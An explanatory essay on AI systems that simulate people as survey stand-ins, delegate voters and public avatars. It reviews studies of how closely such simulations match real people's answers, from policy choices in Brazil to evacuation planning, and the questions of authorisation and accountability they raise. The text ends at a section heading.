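# AI Simulations of People as Independent Actors in Public Life, and What Becomes of Democratic Accountability

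## What it means for a simulated person to act

A simulacrum of a person is an AI system made to say or do what a particular person, or a person of a given kind, would say or do. Researchers and political campaigns use simulacra in place of surveys and focus groups. Some newer systems take part in a group's deliberations or address the public in the name of the person they imitate, often while that person is busy elsewhere. Political theorists have long argued about who may stand in for whom and who must answer for what the stand-in does, and both arguments now apply to software.

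A town council deciding whether to close its main street to cars on Saturdays could have its planning office ask an AI system to answer as several hundred residents, such as a pensioner on a side street, a shop owner, and a parent who drives to football practice. Officials would read the answers, and the councillors would vote. The simulated residents would then be a decision aid, meaning a simulation that informs a human's decision. Campaigns already do something close to this. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of hundreds or even thousands of simulated voters, with varied ages, religions and regional identities, on which a campaign can test its ideas.

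Or the council could put the closure to a direct vote and let residents have software vote for them. Each resident who signs up answers an interview, and on the night a delegate agent casts a ballot while the resident is at work or asleep. A delegate agent is a simulacrum that takes part in a decision on behalf of the person it imitates, called its principal, while that person is absent. Its mandate is whatever the principal has authorised, for how long and within what limits. A mandate might cover only traffic questions and last until the end of the year. Some rule must then combine all the ballots into one result, a step known as aggregation, and a simple majority would do here.

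The mayor's office tells shopkeepers about the closure through a video figure on the town website, which has the mayor's face and voice and replies to complaints at any hour. The figure is an avatar, a simulacrum that speaks to the public with the face, voice or name of a person or an office. Humans may have made the decision it defends, but the avatar might still promise a shopkeeper a loading permit in the mayor's name without the mayor knowing.

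### Imitation, authorisation and the human in between

Discussions of AI systems that simulate people often confuse three questions that have to be answered separately: whom the system imitates, who authorised it, and whether a human approves its output before it takes effect.

Small changes to the council's arrangements can change whether a simulation acts, even when the simulation itself stays the same. If the delegate agent keeps the same model and interview but sends a draft ballot to the resident's phone and waits for the resident to approve it, it becomes a decision aid. If the council adopts a standing rule that the street closes whenever 60 per cent of the planning office's simulated residents approve, their answers can close the street, although no resident authorised any of them. A prankster's copy of the mayor's avatar may look and sound exactly like the official one and differ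 only in lacking authorisation.

A simulacrum acts when its output takes effect on other people without a human first deciding whether it should. This definition doesn't require the software to be conscious or to want anything. A standing order at a bank moves money every month without anyone deciding each time, and no one thinks it has a mind. Acting also doesn't require fidelity, which is how closely a simulacrum's answers or actions match those of the person it imitates. A digital twin (a simulacrum of an identifiable person, built from data about them) with access to a ballot can vote even if it reproduces that person's views poorly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitated.

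Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly separate an AI agent's autonomy from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice that need not follow from capability. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels by varying only that role while holding constant the model, its tools and the request, which comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work and gets search terms and summaries on demand. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent drew up, and can pause the work but cannot take it over. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which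 is the capacity to form an intention (loosely, any impetus for action) and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback.

The scale measures the user's involvement, but in a public decision the person whose involvement matters is often someone else. A resident who never looks at what the delegate agent does would be an observer, at the top of the scale. Yet if the councillors treat the delegates' tally as advice, the councillors still decide whether to close the street.

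### From language model to agent

Most current simulacra are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Because that writing records how people of many kinds talk and behave, a model given a description of a person can continue in something like that person's manner. On its own, the model keeps no record from one conversation to the next, cannot look anything up or press a button, and produces nothing until someone sends it text.

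Engineers add memory, tools and a schedule to the model so that it can act. Memory is a stored record, parts of which the surrounding software includes in the model's input each time it runs. Tools are programs that let the model's output trigger actions, such as fetching a web page or submitting a form. A schedule starts the model without a request from anyone. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for deliberation that combines all three. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a free-text memory of the answers. The user sets a "heartbeat", the interval at which the software starts up. Each time, it goes through the open deliberations and joins those for which the model rates its memory of the user as sufficient. The agent then writes an opinion and submits it without contacting the user, who can edit or withdraw it later.

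There is no agreed point at which a model with such additions becomes an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace inconsistent uses of the word in computer science back to the 1970s. They organise their survey around degrees of "agenticness" along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). They also compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which concerns systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. The difference matters for simulated people because OpenAI's wording presupposes a principal, and so makes authorisation part of what "agent" means, while Anthropic's mentions no principal and would cover a fake mayor as well as a real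 mayor's avatar.

### From a simulated town to unattended agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) showed what memory and planning add to a model. The researchers built Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*, and filled it with 25 characters run by ChatGPT. A one-paragraph description gave each character an occupation and relationships. The software kept a "memory stream" of everything that happened to each character and, for each new moment, retrieved records based on how recent, important and relevant they were. The model also condensed the records into broader conclusions, a step called reflection, and drew up plans for the day. These conclusions and plans were added to the stream.

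The researchers then gave a single character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, invitations spread through the town, one character asked another along as a date, and a group arrived at the party at the right time, though nobody had scripted any of this. The characters' interview answers were less believable when the researchers cut off access to memory, reflection or planning. Even with the full system, characters sometimes failed to retrieve the relevant memory, embellished what they did retrieve, or spoke with the underlying model's stiff politeness. In a footnote, the researchers caution that phrases about characters doing things or going places are shorthand, and compare the characters to animated Disney figures, which seem alive without having genuine agency. The characters acted in a limited sense, because no human approved each invitation, but their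 actions had no effect outside the game.

César Hidalgo proposed a political role for such software before it existed. *Augmented Democracy*, the written companion to his 2018 TED talk, suggested that every citizen might have a digital twin to predict how that citizen would vote on each bill before parliament. In his view, more voting websites would not help because people lack the time to use them. When Madrid let its residents allocate 30 million euros of public investment online, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that put Senate bills to the public had run for over a decade and still got only a few thousand votes per bill.

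In Hidalgo's design, the twin would learn from questionnaires, its owner's corrections and, if the owner agreed, reading habits and purchases. The owner would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. Hidalgo used "digital twin", "software agent" and "avatar" as synonyms, and his definition let the twin either inform a person's decision or make it, so the proposal covers both decision aids and delegate agents. He noted that if every twin copied the votes of the local member of congress, the result would be exactly the existing system. He proposed unofficial, non-binding experiments and thought the technology was not yet ready.

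Software that works unattended has since become an ordinary product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents. Developers released 24 of them, or gave them major new agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. On a five-level scale of user involvement, the index places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where the user approves actions or only watches. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 during design and 3 to 5 in use. The index covers agents in general, most of which don't have to resemble anyone, but a delegate agent requires little more than the same technology and a description of a person. By 2026 there was also Moltbook, a discussion site where, according to Low and colleagues, autonomous agents post and form communities while humans watch.

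### Sorting the systems that imitate people

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest scheme for classifying systems that simulate people. It uses the word "automaton" to stress that they are mechanical. It sorts them by what they simulate, for what use, under whose control, and with what impact on people. It also names four roles. The target is the person, group or generic human whom the system imitates. An interactor deals with the simulation directly, a spectator only observes it, and an operator builds, deploys or runs it. One person can hold several roles, as when someone talks to a replica of themselves.

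Olteanu and colleagues classify systems that replace their target by what the replacement is for. It may relieve the target of drudgery or danger, substitute for a target who is unavailable or wants to delegate, or displace the target, usually to save an operator money. A broadcaster can use the same AI newsreaders to shield journalists from political retribution, which is relief, or to do without paid presenters, which is displacement. A resident's delegate agent is a substitute. If the council stopped consulting residents because simulated ones were cheaper, that would be displacement. The planning office's survey, so long as officials only learn from it, falls under a different use in the scheme, the study of human behaviour.

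The other part grades control over the simulation in five steps (none, being consulted, being included, being in control, and ownership), which treats authorisation as more than a yes or no. A mayor might decide that the avatar should exist but have no say over which topics it discusses. The scheme has no separate axis for whether a human decides before an output takes effect. It gives fully autonomous agents as an example of no control, the same grade that covers deepfakes of unsuspecting people. A delegate agent is hard to place if its principal set every limit in advance but had no control over the particular vote.

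### Representation and accountability

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's simplest definition of representing, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), is making present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes several senses of the word that she distinguished. Formal representation covers authorisation, the process by which a representative obtains the position, and answerability, the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Neither provides a standard for how well the representative behaves while in the position. Descriptive representation is the degree to which the representative resembles the represented in looks, interests or experience. Substantive representation means advancing policies that serve their interests. In symbolic representation, a representative stands for people to the extent that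 they accept the representative as doing so. These ideas can conflict, and whether a simulation can satisfy any of them is disputed.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor, who may be an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be legal penalties, and can include a call for a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. They need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely providing information. Bovens therefore distinguishes accountability from transparency, which need not involve scrutiny by any particular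 forum, and from consultation, which informs a decision before it is made. A council that published every answer from its simulated residents would be transparent, but it would be accountable in Bovens's sense only if it also had to defend its use of those answers to a forum that could question and judge it, and could face consequences as a result.

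## How a simulated person is built and how well it matches

Before a delegate agent can vote on the Saturday street closure, someone has to collect material about the resident it represents, give it to a language model, ask the question, and check how often the model answers as the resident would have. Researchers who simulate people follow the same steps, but they disagree a good deal about how well the simulations match the people, partly because they collect different material and partly because they measure a match differently.

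### From a person to a prompt

The easiest material to obtain is a demographic profile, such as age, sex, education, region and political leaning. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, built simulated Brazilian voters from such profiles. One version of their prompt began, in Portuguese, by telling the model to imagine being a male, left-wing Brazilian voter. More material is available on politicians. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, connected simulations of Swiss members of parliament to structured databases of each member's legislative record between 2003 and 2023.

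Ordinary residents have no such record, so researchers have to question them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer used a script from an existing sociological study, the American Voices Project, and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered the participant's life story and subjects such as whether anyone in the family had been arrested. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also filled in long questionnaires, and the researchers paid them $60.

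Most projects then paste this material into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with an instruction to answer as the person would. If the material is too long or keeps growing, software can store it in a memory like the one in Smallville. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples so that its internal weights change. Developers rarely fine-tune a separate model for each person. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo fine-tuned each of their models on many people's choices and still put the individual's details in the prompt.

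Whatever the method, a simulated person's answers come partly from material about that person and partly from what the model has learned about people in general. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park, who also led the Smallville project, says the model tries to role-play the person it interviewed. He compares this to a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer.

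Researchers test a simulation by asking it a question that the real person has already answered, leaving that answer out of the prompt. They can count exact matches when the question has a few fixed options, and may give partial credit for close answers when it uses a scale from 1 to 7. They can also calculate a correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers have simulations that gave higher answers too. Simulations can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

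### What 85 per cent means

Park and colleagues tested their simulations mainly on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The 2024 version of their paper reported a score of 85 per cent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. It is therefore not the share of questions on which the simulation matched the person.

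People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and used the agreement between the two rounds as their benchmark. Suppose a resident answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of those answers in the second round. If the simulation matches 68 of the original answers, its score is 68 divided by 80, or 85 per cent. They divide because it would be odd to expect software to match people's answers more closely than people do themselves. But a delegate agent that matched the resident's answers at the same 68 per cent rate would still cast 32 of 100 ballots differently from those original answers.

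For the latest version of the paper, the researchers reran the simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the raw percentages. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The last column below shows each result divided by that figure.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
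| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% |

Giving everybody the most common answer, with no simulation, already scores 75 per cent after the division. A demographic profile adds almost nothing to that, which is a serious problem for anyone who builds synthetic voters from age, race and party alone. The study's real achievement is that the interview scores about nine points higher than the profile.

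A conventional statistical model using only demographics and the person's other survey answers reached 72.6 per cent, almost the same as the best simulation without fine-tuning. However, both the statistical model and the fine-tuned model in the last row had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. A simulation that works from a prompt can predict answers to questions nobody has answered yet, as a delegate agent would often have to do.

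To keep the interviews from giving away the survey answers, the researchers compared 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions. Even so, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave grounds for inferring it for about another four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor. Removing a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

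The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given a demographic profile and 0.29 for those given both interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture people's expressed values but perhaps not how those values translate into behaviour when incentives change. It is unclear whether voting is more like answering a survey or making a choice with something at stake.

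Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before that, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Unfamiliar questions

A group led by researchers at Columbia University has put simulated people through a harder test, starting with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans. Each person answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, in four sittings that took 145 minutes on average. The dataset's creators used these answers to build what they call digital twins. On questions held back from the same dataset, the twins were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent when that figure is divided by how consistently people answered the same questions themselves.

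Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and many used questions that had never been published. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses, so a twin scored 0.833 if it answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person had answered 5. Twins built from the full 500 answers averaged 0.748. The same model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not statistically significantly different from the score of the twins built from all 500 answers.

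Correlations were weak too, averaging 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. The extra data did help here, since demographic facts alone gave 0.145. The researchers use an example to explain how correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point either way, but only the twins built from the full data put the two people in the right order.

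The results were hardly better for a whole group. The twins' average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking ten people at random. The twins' answers were more alike than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Despite the 500 responses in the prompt, their answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they imitated.

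Part of the gap between these results and those of Park and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. The earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper calculated correlations across questions for each person, and a simulation can score well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, which requires telling one person from another. The choice of model explains less of the gap, because Peng and colleagues started with GPT-4.1 but still got poor results with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

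The subject of the questions probably matters more. In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model. Simulations given only a demographic profile agreed with the generic model 75 per cent of the time and with the person they simulated 61 per cent of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. So a detailed account of a person can make the model's answers individual, at least on attitude questions like those in the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues warn that the material has to fit the later questions. An interview about fashion, for example, would not be worth doing for a task about exercise. A delegate agent for the street closure would presumably do better with an interview about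 shopping and parking than with one about the resident's childhood.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported that surveys of digital twins did a poor job of estimating public opinion (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Both faults are consistent with a model that defaults to the answers of a typical group member.

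### Choosing between policies in Brazil

The Brazilian study came closer to an actual political decision. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website called Brazucracia to compare policies two at a time and choose one from each pair. The organisers took the 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. A volunteer might choose between acting against tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies. The site collected 8,719 choices.

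Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2, the best of the six, was 77 per cent accurate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were about 70 per cent accurate, according to Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, which includes the study as its first chapter. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models had only a demographic profile of each volunteer in the second half and none of that person's own choices, so the result shows how well a profile predicts choices once a model has learned from similar people. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

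The researchers mainly compared the six models with what they call a bundle rule. Elections make voters choose between bundles of policies, and the rule assumes that people want everything in their side's bundle. It predicts that a left-wing volunteer always picks Lula's policy over Bolsonaro's, and a conservative the reverse. The researchers split the choices into four groups, by whether the volunteer was left-wing or conservative and whose policy the volunteer had picked. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For left-wing volunteers who had picked a policy of Lula's, every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the rule. The models also predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. This is the study's best evidence that a simulation can carry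 more information than a party label.

The researchers measured the group's preferences by each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They then tested how well a small sample of volunteers reproduced the win rates of all 267. A random 5 per cent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation between policies. Adding predicted choices for another fifth of the volunteers, from a model trained on those 13, raised this to about 75 per cent. When the initial sample was a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points.

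These gains were measured among the 267 people who used the website, who were not a representative sample of Brazilians. They also show that a group's predicted ranking of policies can be fairly accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong, because some errors cancel out, though errors in the same direction do not. The models also sometimes changed their answer when the same two policies appeared in the opposite order, and in some cases gave consistent answers less than 70 per cent of the time.

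### Judging a stand-in by the outcome

All of these studies test whether the simulation gives the same answer as the person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this test is too strict for a representative, because the way someone phrases a point may make no difference to what the group decides. They argue that it is also too lax, because a small early mismatch can grow into a large one over several rounds.

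They begin with a description of collective decisions in general. At any moment there is a situation *x*, consisting of the question and everything that has happened so far. The participants respond with utterances *u*. A procedure *τ* turns the situation and the utterances into the next situation, and so on until there is an outcome *ω*. Let *π* stand for how the real participants would behave in every situation, and *π′* for the behaviour of the same group with simulations in place of some or all of them. *Q* is a way of valuing what happens from each participant's point of view. Jarrett and colleagues, in slightly different notation, define three ways in which the simulated group can be equivalent to the real one:

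- Same words: *π′*(*u* | *x*) = *π*(*u* | *x*) for every *x* and *u*. In any situation, the simulated group would make each possible set of remarks with the same probability as the real one.
- Same next step: for every procedure and every *Q* under consideration, the expected value of *Q*(*x′*, *u′*), where *x′* and *u′* are the next situation and the responses to it, is the same for *π′* as for *π*.
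- Same final payoff: when the procedure runs to its end, the expected value of the outcome to each participant is the same, so that E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π′*, *τ*] = E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*, *τ*].

The definitions are nested. A simulation that uses the same words also produces the same next step, and one that produces the same next step also produces the same final payoff, given a technical condition on which valuations count. The reverse does not hold. In their proof, Jarrett and colleagues construct a stand-in that makes the same points as the real participants with the same probabilities but always in one fixed style. If style never affects what the outcome is worth, this stand-in passes the final-payoff test, although it is not a copy. If one admits every conceivable procedure and valuation, on the other hand, the next-step test becomes as strict as the same-words test, because some valuation will pick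 up any difference in wording. For this reason they prefer the final-payoff definition, which leads to their measure of representativity:

Representativity(*π*, *π′*) = max over *τ* ∈ *T* and *Q* ∈ *𝒬* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*, *τ*], E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π′*, *τ*] )

*T* is the set of procedures, *𝒬* the set of valuations, and *L* a measure of the distance between two results. To apply the formula, one runs each procedure once with the real people and once with the stand-ins, works out what the outcomes are worth to the participants on average, and takes the largest difference. Despite its name, the formula measures a gap, so zero is perfect and a higher number means a worse representative.

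The experiment used one procedure, in which an AI mediator helps small groups agree on a statement. Groups of three to five people in the UK received a question such as whether the country should adopt a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. Participants did not see one another's contributions. Researchers drew the questions from a pool of 5,645, which they had made by having a language model imitate 175 handwritten examples and then removing unsuitable results by hand. The data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people.

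Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the participants' critiques with simulated ones. They fine-tuned two language models, one with a billion weights and one with 30 billion, on real critiques. The prompt contained the participant's opinion on the question, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions. Including the material from other questions worked much better than including demographic facts. The researchers tested the models on people and questions absent from the training data. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller model blandly endorsed the draft. The larger one agreed with the draft but added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave.

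When fine-tuned models wrote the critiques, the final statement scored about as well as the one based on the real critiques, whether the researchers replaced one participant's critique or everybody's. Models without fine-tuning lowered the score noticeably in both cases. The scores came from another model, which predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a statement. No participant rated the statements based on simulated critiques, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement would be the firmest test. They also had the participants' real opinions to work from, which a delegate agent for an absent resident might not have.

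In a separate comparison, a large language model rated the final statements. When a stand-in supplied only one person's critique, the ratings were about equal whether the stand-in was good or poor. The quality of the stand-ins made a large difference only when they replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues think this was because the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest.

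How faithful a simulation is therefore depends on the procedure it is used in, and a good score in one procedure doesn't guarantee a good score in another. In a yes-or-no vote on the street closure, an agent that always picks the resident's side but misstates the resident's reasons is a perfect stand-in. The same agent could do real damage in a process that drafts a joint statement, because there the reasons determine what the text contains.

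Suppose 80 of 100 residents want the street closed, and the delegate agent of one of those 80 votes against it by mistake. The street still closes, so the mistake doesn't count against the agent on this measure. An agent could vote against its principal every time and still look like a good representative, as long as the principal's vote never changed a result. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but how well that works depends on which procedures are tested, and the experiment tested only one. Residents may reasonably care how their agent voted, even when it made no difference.

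### What the scores leave out

Fidelity scores measure how well a simulation matches a person at one time. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks because few attitudes should change in that time. They interviewed the participants in the summer of 2024, so a model that answers from those transcripts in late 2026 is imitating them as they were in 2024. None of these studies measured whether a simulation changes its position when the person would, for instance after a neighbour describes trying to reach the chemist with a walking frame. The critiques in the consensus experiment come closest, because participants wrote them in response to a text they had just read.

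New issues pose another problem. Peng and colleagues tested whether their digital twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included the classic experiment. High scores on familiar questions may therefore partly reflect memorized results as well as an accurate model of the person. Delegate agents are also harder to test where they would be more useful. If a resident has never thought about the street closure and has no time to, there is no answer to compare with the agent's vote.

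Average scores also hide differences between groups. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted left-wing volunteers better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. Smith found synthetic surveys especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. If delegate agents with such gaps cast people's votes, they would get some groups' ballots wrong more often than others'.

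Researchers disagree about whether more detail reduces bias. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary of the Columbia group's work, reports that richer descriptions of people made the simulated results more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in simulations based on people's own interviews and survey answers. Using this material instead of demographic profiles reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2. The remaining gap was as large as the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers, so the model may not have caused it. The gap by education also shrank, from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew. People who had not finished high school made up only 2.3 per cent of the sample, against a target of 10.6 per cent, so the evidence is weakest for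 some of the people the Columbia twins matched least well.

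## Simulated publics as an aid to policy

A planning office that asks simulated residents about a Saturday street closure can tolerate many wrong answers, because nobody's ballot depends on them and councillors still make the decision. Most organisations start with this kind of use. A government department, party or company wants to know how people would react to something, and asking real people would be slow, expensive or impossible. Emergency planners perhaps have the best reason to use simulations, since they can't stage a bomb threat in a full stadium to see which way the crowd runs.

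### Rehearsing an evacuation

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets planners try out an evacuation on a simulated crowd. The researchers developed it with a university's emergency preparedness team, whose hardest event is an outdoor graduation ceremony for about 12,000 people. The simulation has 12,278 agents, each with a persona and most with relatives or friends in the crowd.

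A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chooses an agent's destination and writes a reason. Conventional software then moves the agent across a map of the stadium, slows it down in dense crowds, simulates the spread of fire and calculates deaths. The software calls the language model only when an agent's situation changes, such as by a new announcement or a nearby threat. Agents who arrived together discuss where to go, and if they can't agree within three rounds, the software picks a destination for them. Most rounds of the simulation take about a second, so a group of planners can watch the results together.

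The planners can open an exit, block an aisle, place police or volunteer coordinators, start a fire or reword the public announcement. They do this by clicking on the map or typing or speaking a request. The software saves the full state of the simulation after every round, so the planners can branch from an earlier one. If a crush forms at one exit in round 60, they can return to round 40, move two coordinators and compare the two versions.

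Five members of the team tested the system. After a guided tornado exercise, each spent 45 minutes alone on a plan for an active shooter, and three of them then worked on a shooter plan together. In the individual shooter sessions, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes. They noticed that under some conditions only one exit had a ramp, so people who needed it would have to cross the whole field during a shooting. The team had never raised this in its tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an emergency around a map. The planners also began to debate whether to make any announcement during a shooting. One was frustrated when agents ignored his announcement and kept walking towards an exit near a fire, but then recognised that his expectations had biased his planning.

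The simulation also went wrong in ways the planners could see. In the shooter scenario, agents gathered in orderly groups when real people would have scattered. One planner questioned the agents and found that they did this because they were waiting for their group to agree. Another thought the agents' answers were too similar for a crowd of 12,000.

Li and colleagues say the system is not meant to produce forecasts or final recommendations, and they did not compare it with other planning methods. The joint session ended with the fewest deaths, but the death toll depends partly on settings the researchers chose rather than measured, such as the probability of a stampede. The finding about the ramp is much more reliable because it follows from the stadium map and doesn't depend on how the agents behave.

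### How the planners came to trust it

The same university team had already changed some of its procedures after using an earlier simulation. Li, Das and Shirado developed it with the team over 16 months and describe it in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025). The first version modelled how students might misread and pass on a lockdown message. The officials doubted its value because they could not check it against what students really write to one another. They were more receptive to a simulation of the crowd leaving the graduation ceremony, something they watch every year. The simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one did.

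Li and colleagues call the next step a "trust bootstrap". After checking the simulation against an ordinary afternoon, the officials were willing to use it for storms and bomb threats. In August 2025 they adopted two proposals as standard procedure. One was to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and the other was to use different evacuation procedures for different emergencies. A third proposal, to open an unused exit, cut the simulated time for evacuating 80 per cent of the crowd by 23 per cent and went to a formal feasibility review. In its official report on the event, the team committed to using the simulation again.

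The weak point is using routine behavior to predict behavior in an emergency. If a simulation matches how people move on an ordinary afternoon, that is good evidence that it gets walking speeds and bottlenecks right, but very little evidence that it gets fear right. The orderly groups in the later WhatIf sessions were a failure of this kind, although that system used a smaller model.

### A simulated election and a real one

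Researchers can sometimes compare a simulated population with a real field experiment. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users showed some a reminder to vote and others the same reminder with the faces of friends who had voted. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, rebuilt this experiment with 20,000 agents. The agents' demographics came from US census data and their connections from a real Twitter network. A model gave each agent a political stance, such as "consistent progressive voter". Agents with more education and more demanding jobs ran on more capable versions of GPT-4.1.

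The simulation covered the 30 days before an election. Whenever an agent logged in, it received up to five posts, could like or answer them, and rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Some agents saw a banner urging them to vote, and others saw the same banner with a count of likely voters and the user numbers of people they followed who planned to vote. On election day, the model determined whether each agent voted.

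In the simulation, as in the Facebook experiment, the message about other people's plans worked much better than the plain one. But the simulation overstated the message's direct effect on turnout tenfold, at 3.9 percentage points compared with 0.39 in the experiment.

Friends had too little influence in the simulation. When every agent saw the social message, turnout rose by 5.6 points, of which about 1.7 came from agents influencing one another, or 0.4 indirect votes for each direct one. The Facebook experiment produced about 280,000 votes through friends and 60,000 directly, or 4.7 indirect votes for each direct one. A campaign could have used the simulation to choose between the two messages. A campaign that also used it to set a budget would have expected far too many votes and underestimated the share that would come through friends.

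Shirani and Bayati offer several explanations. Their agents saw the message for weeks, while Facebook's users saw it for one day, and other studies of contacting voters have found effects of 1 to 10 per cent. The agents also had no distractions or offline life. In Kwok (2025), *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, Shirani gives the example of a user who sees the message, then a friend's post about a football match, and forgets the election. He adds that seeing his wife vote would mean a lot to him.

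The paper also suggests that the agents' stated intentions reliably predicted whether they voted. This is weak evidence about people, because the election-day prompt included the agent's latest intention and an instruction to take it into account.

### Who already asks simulated people

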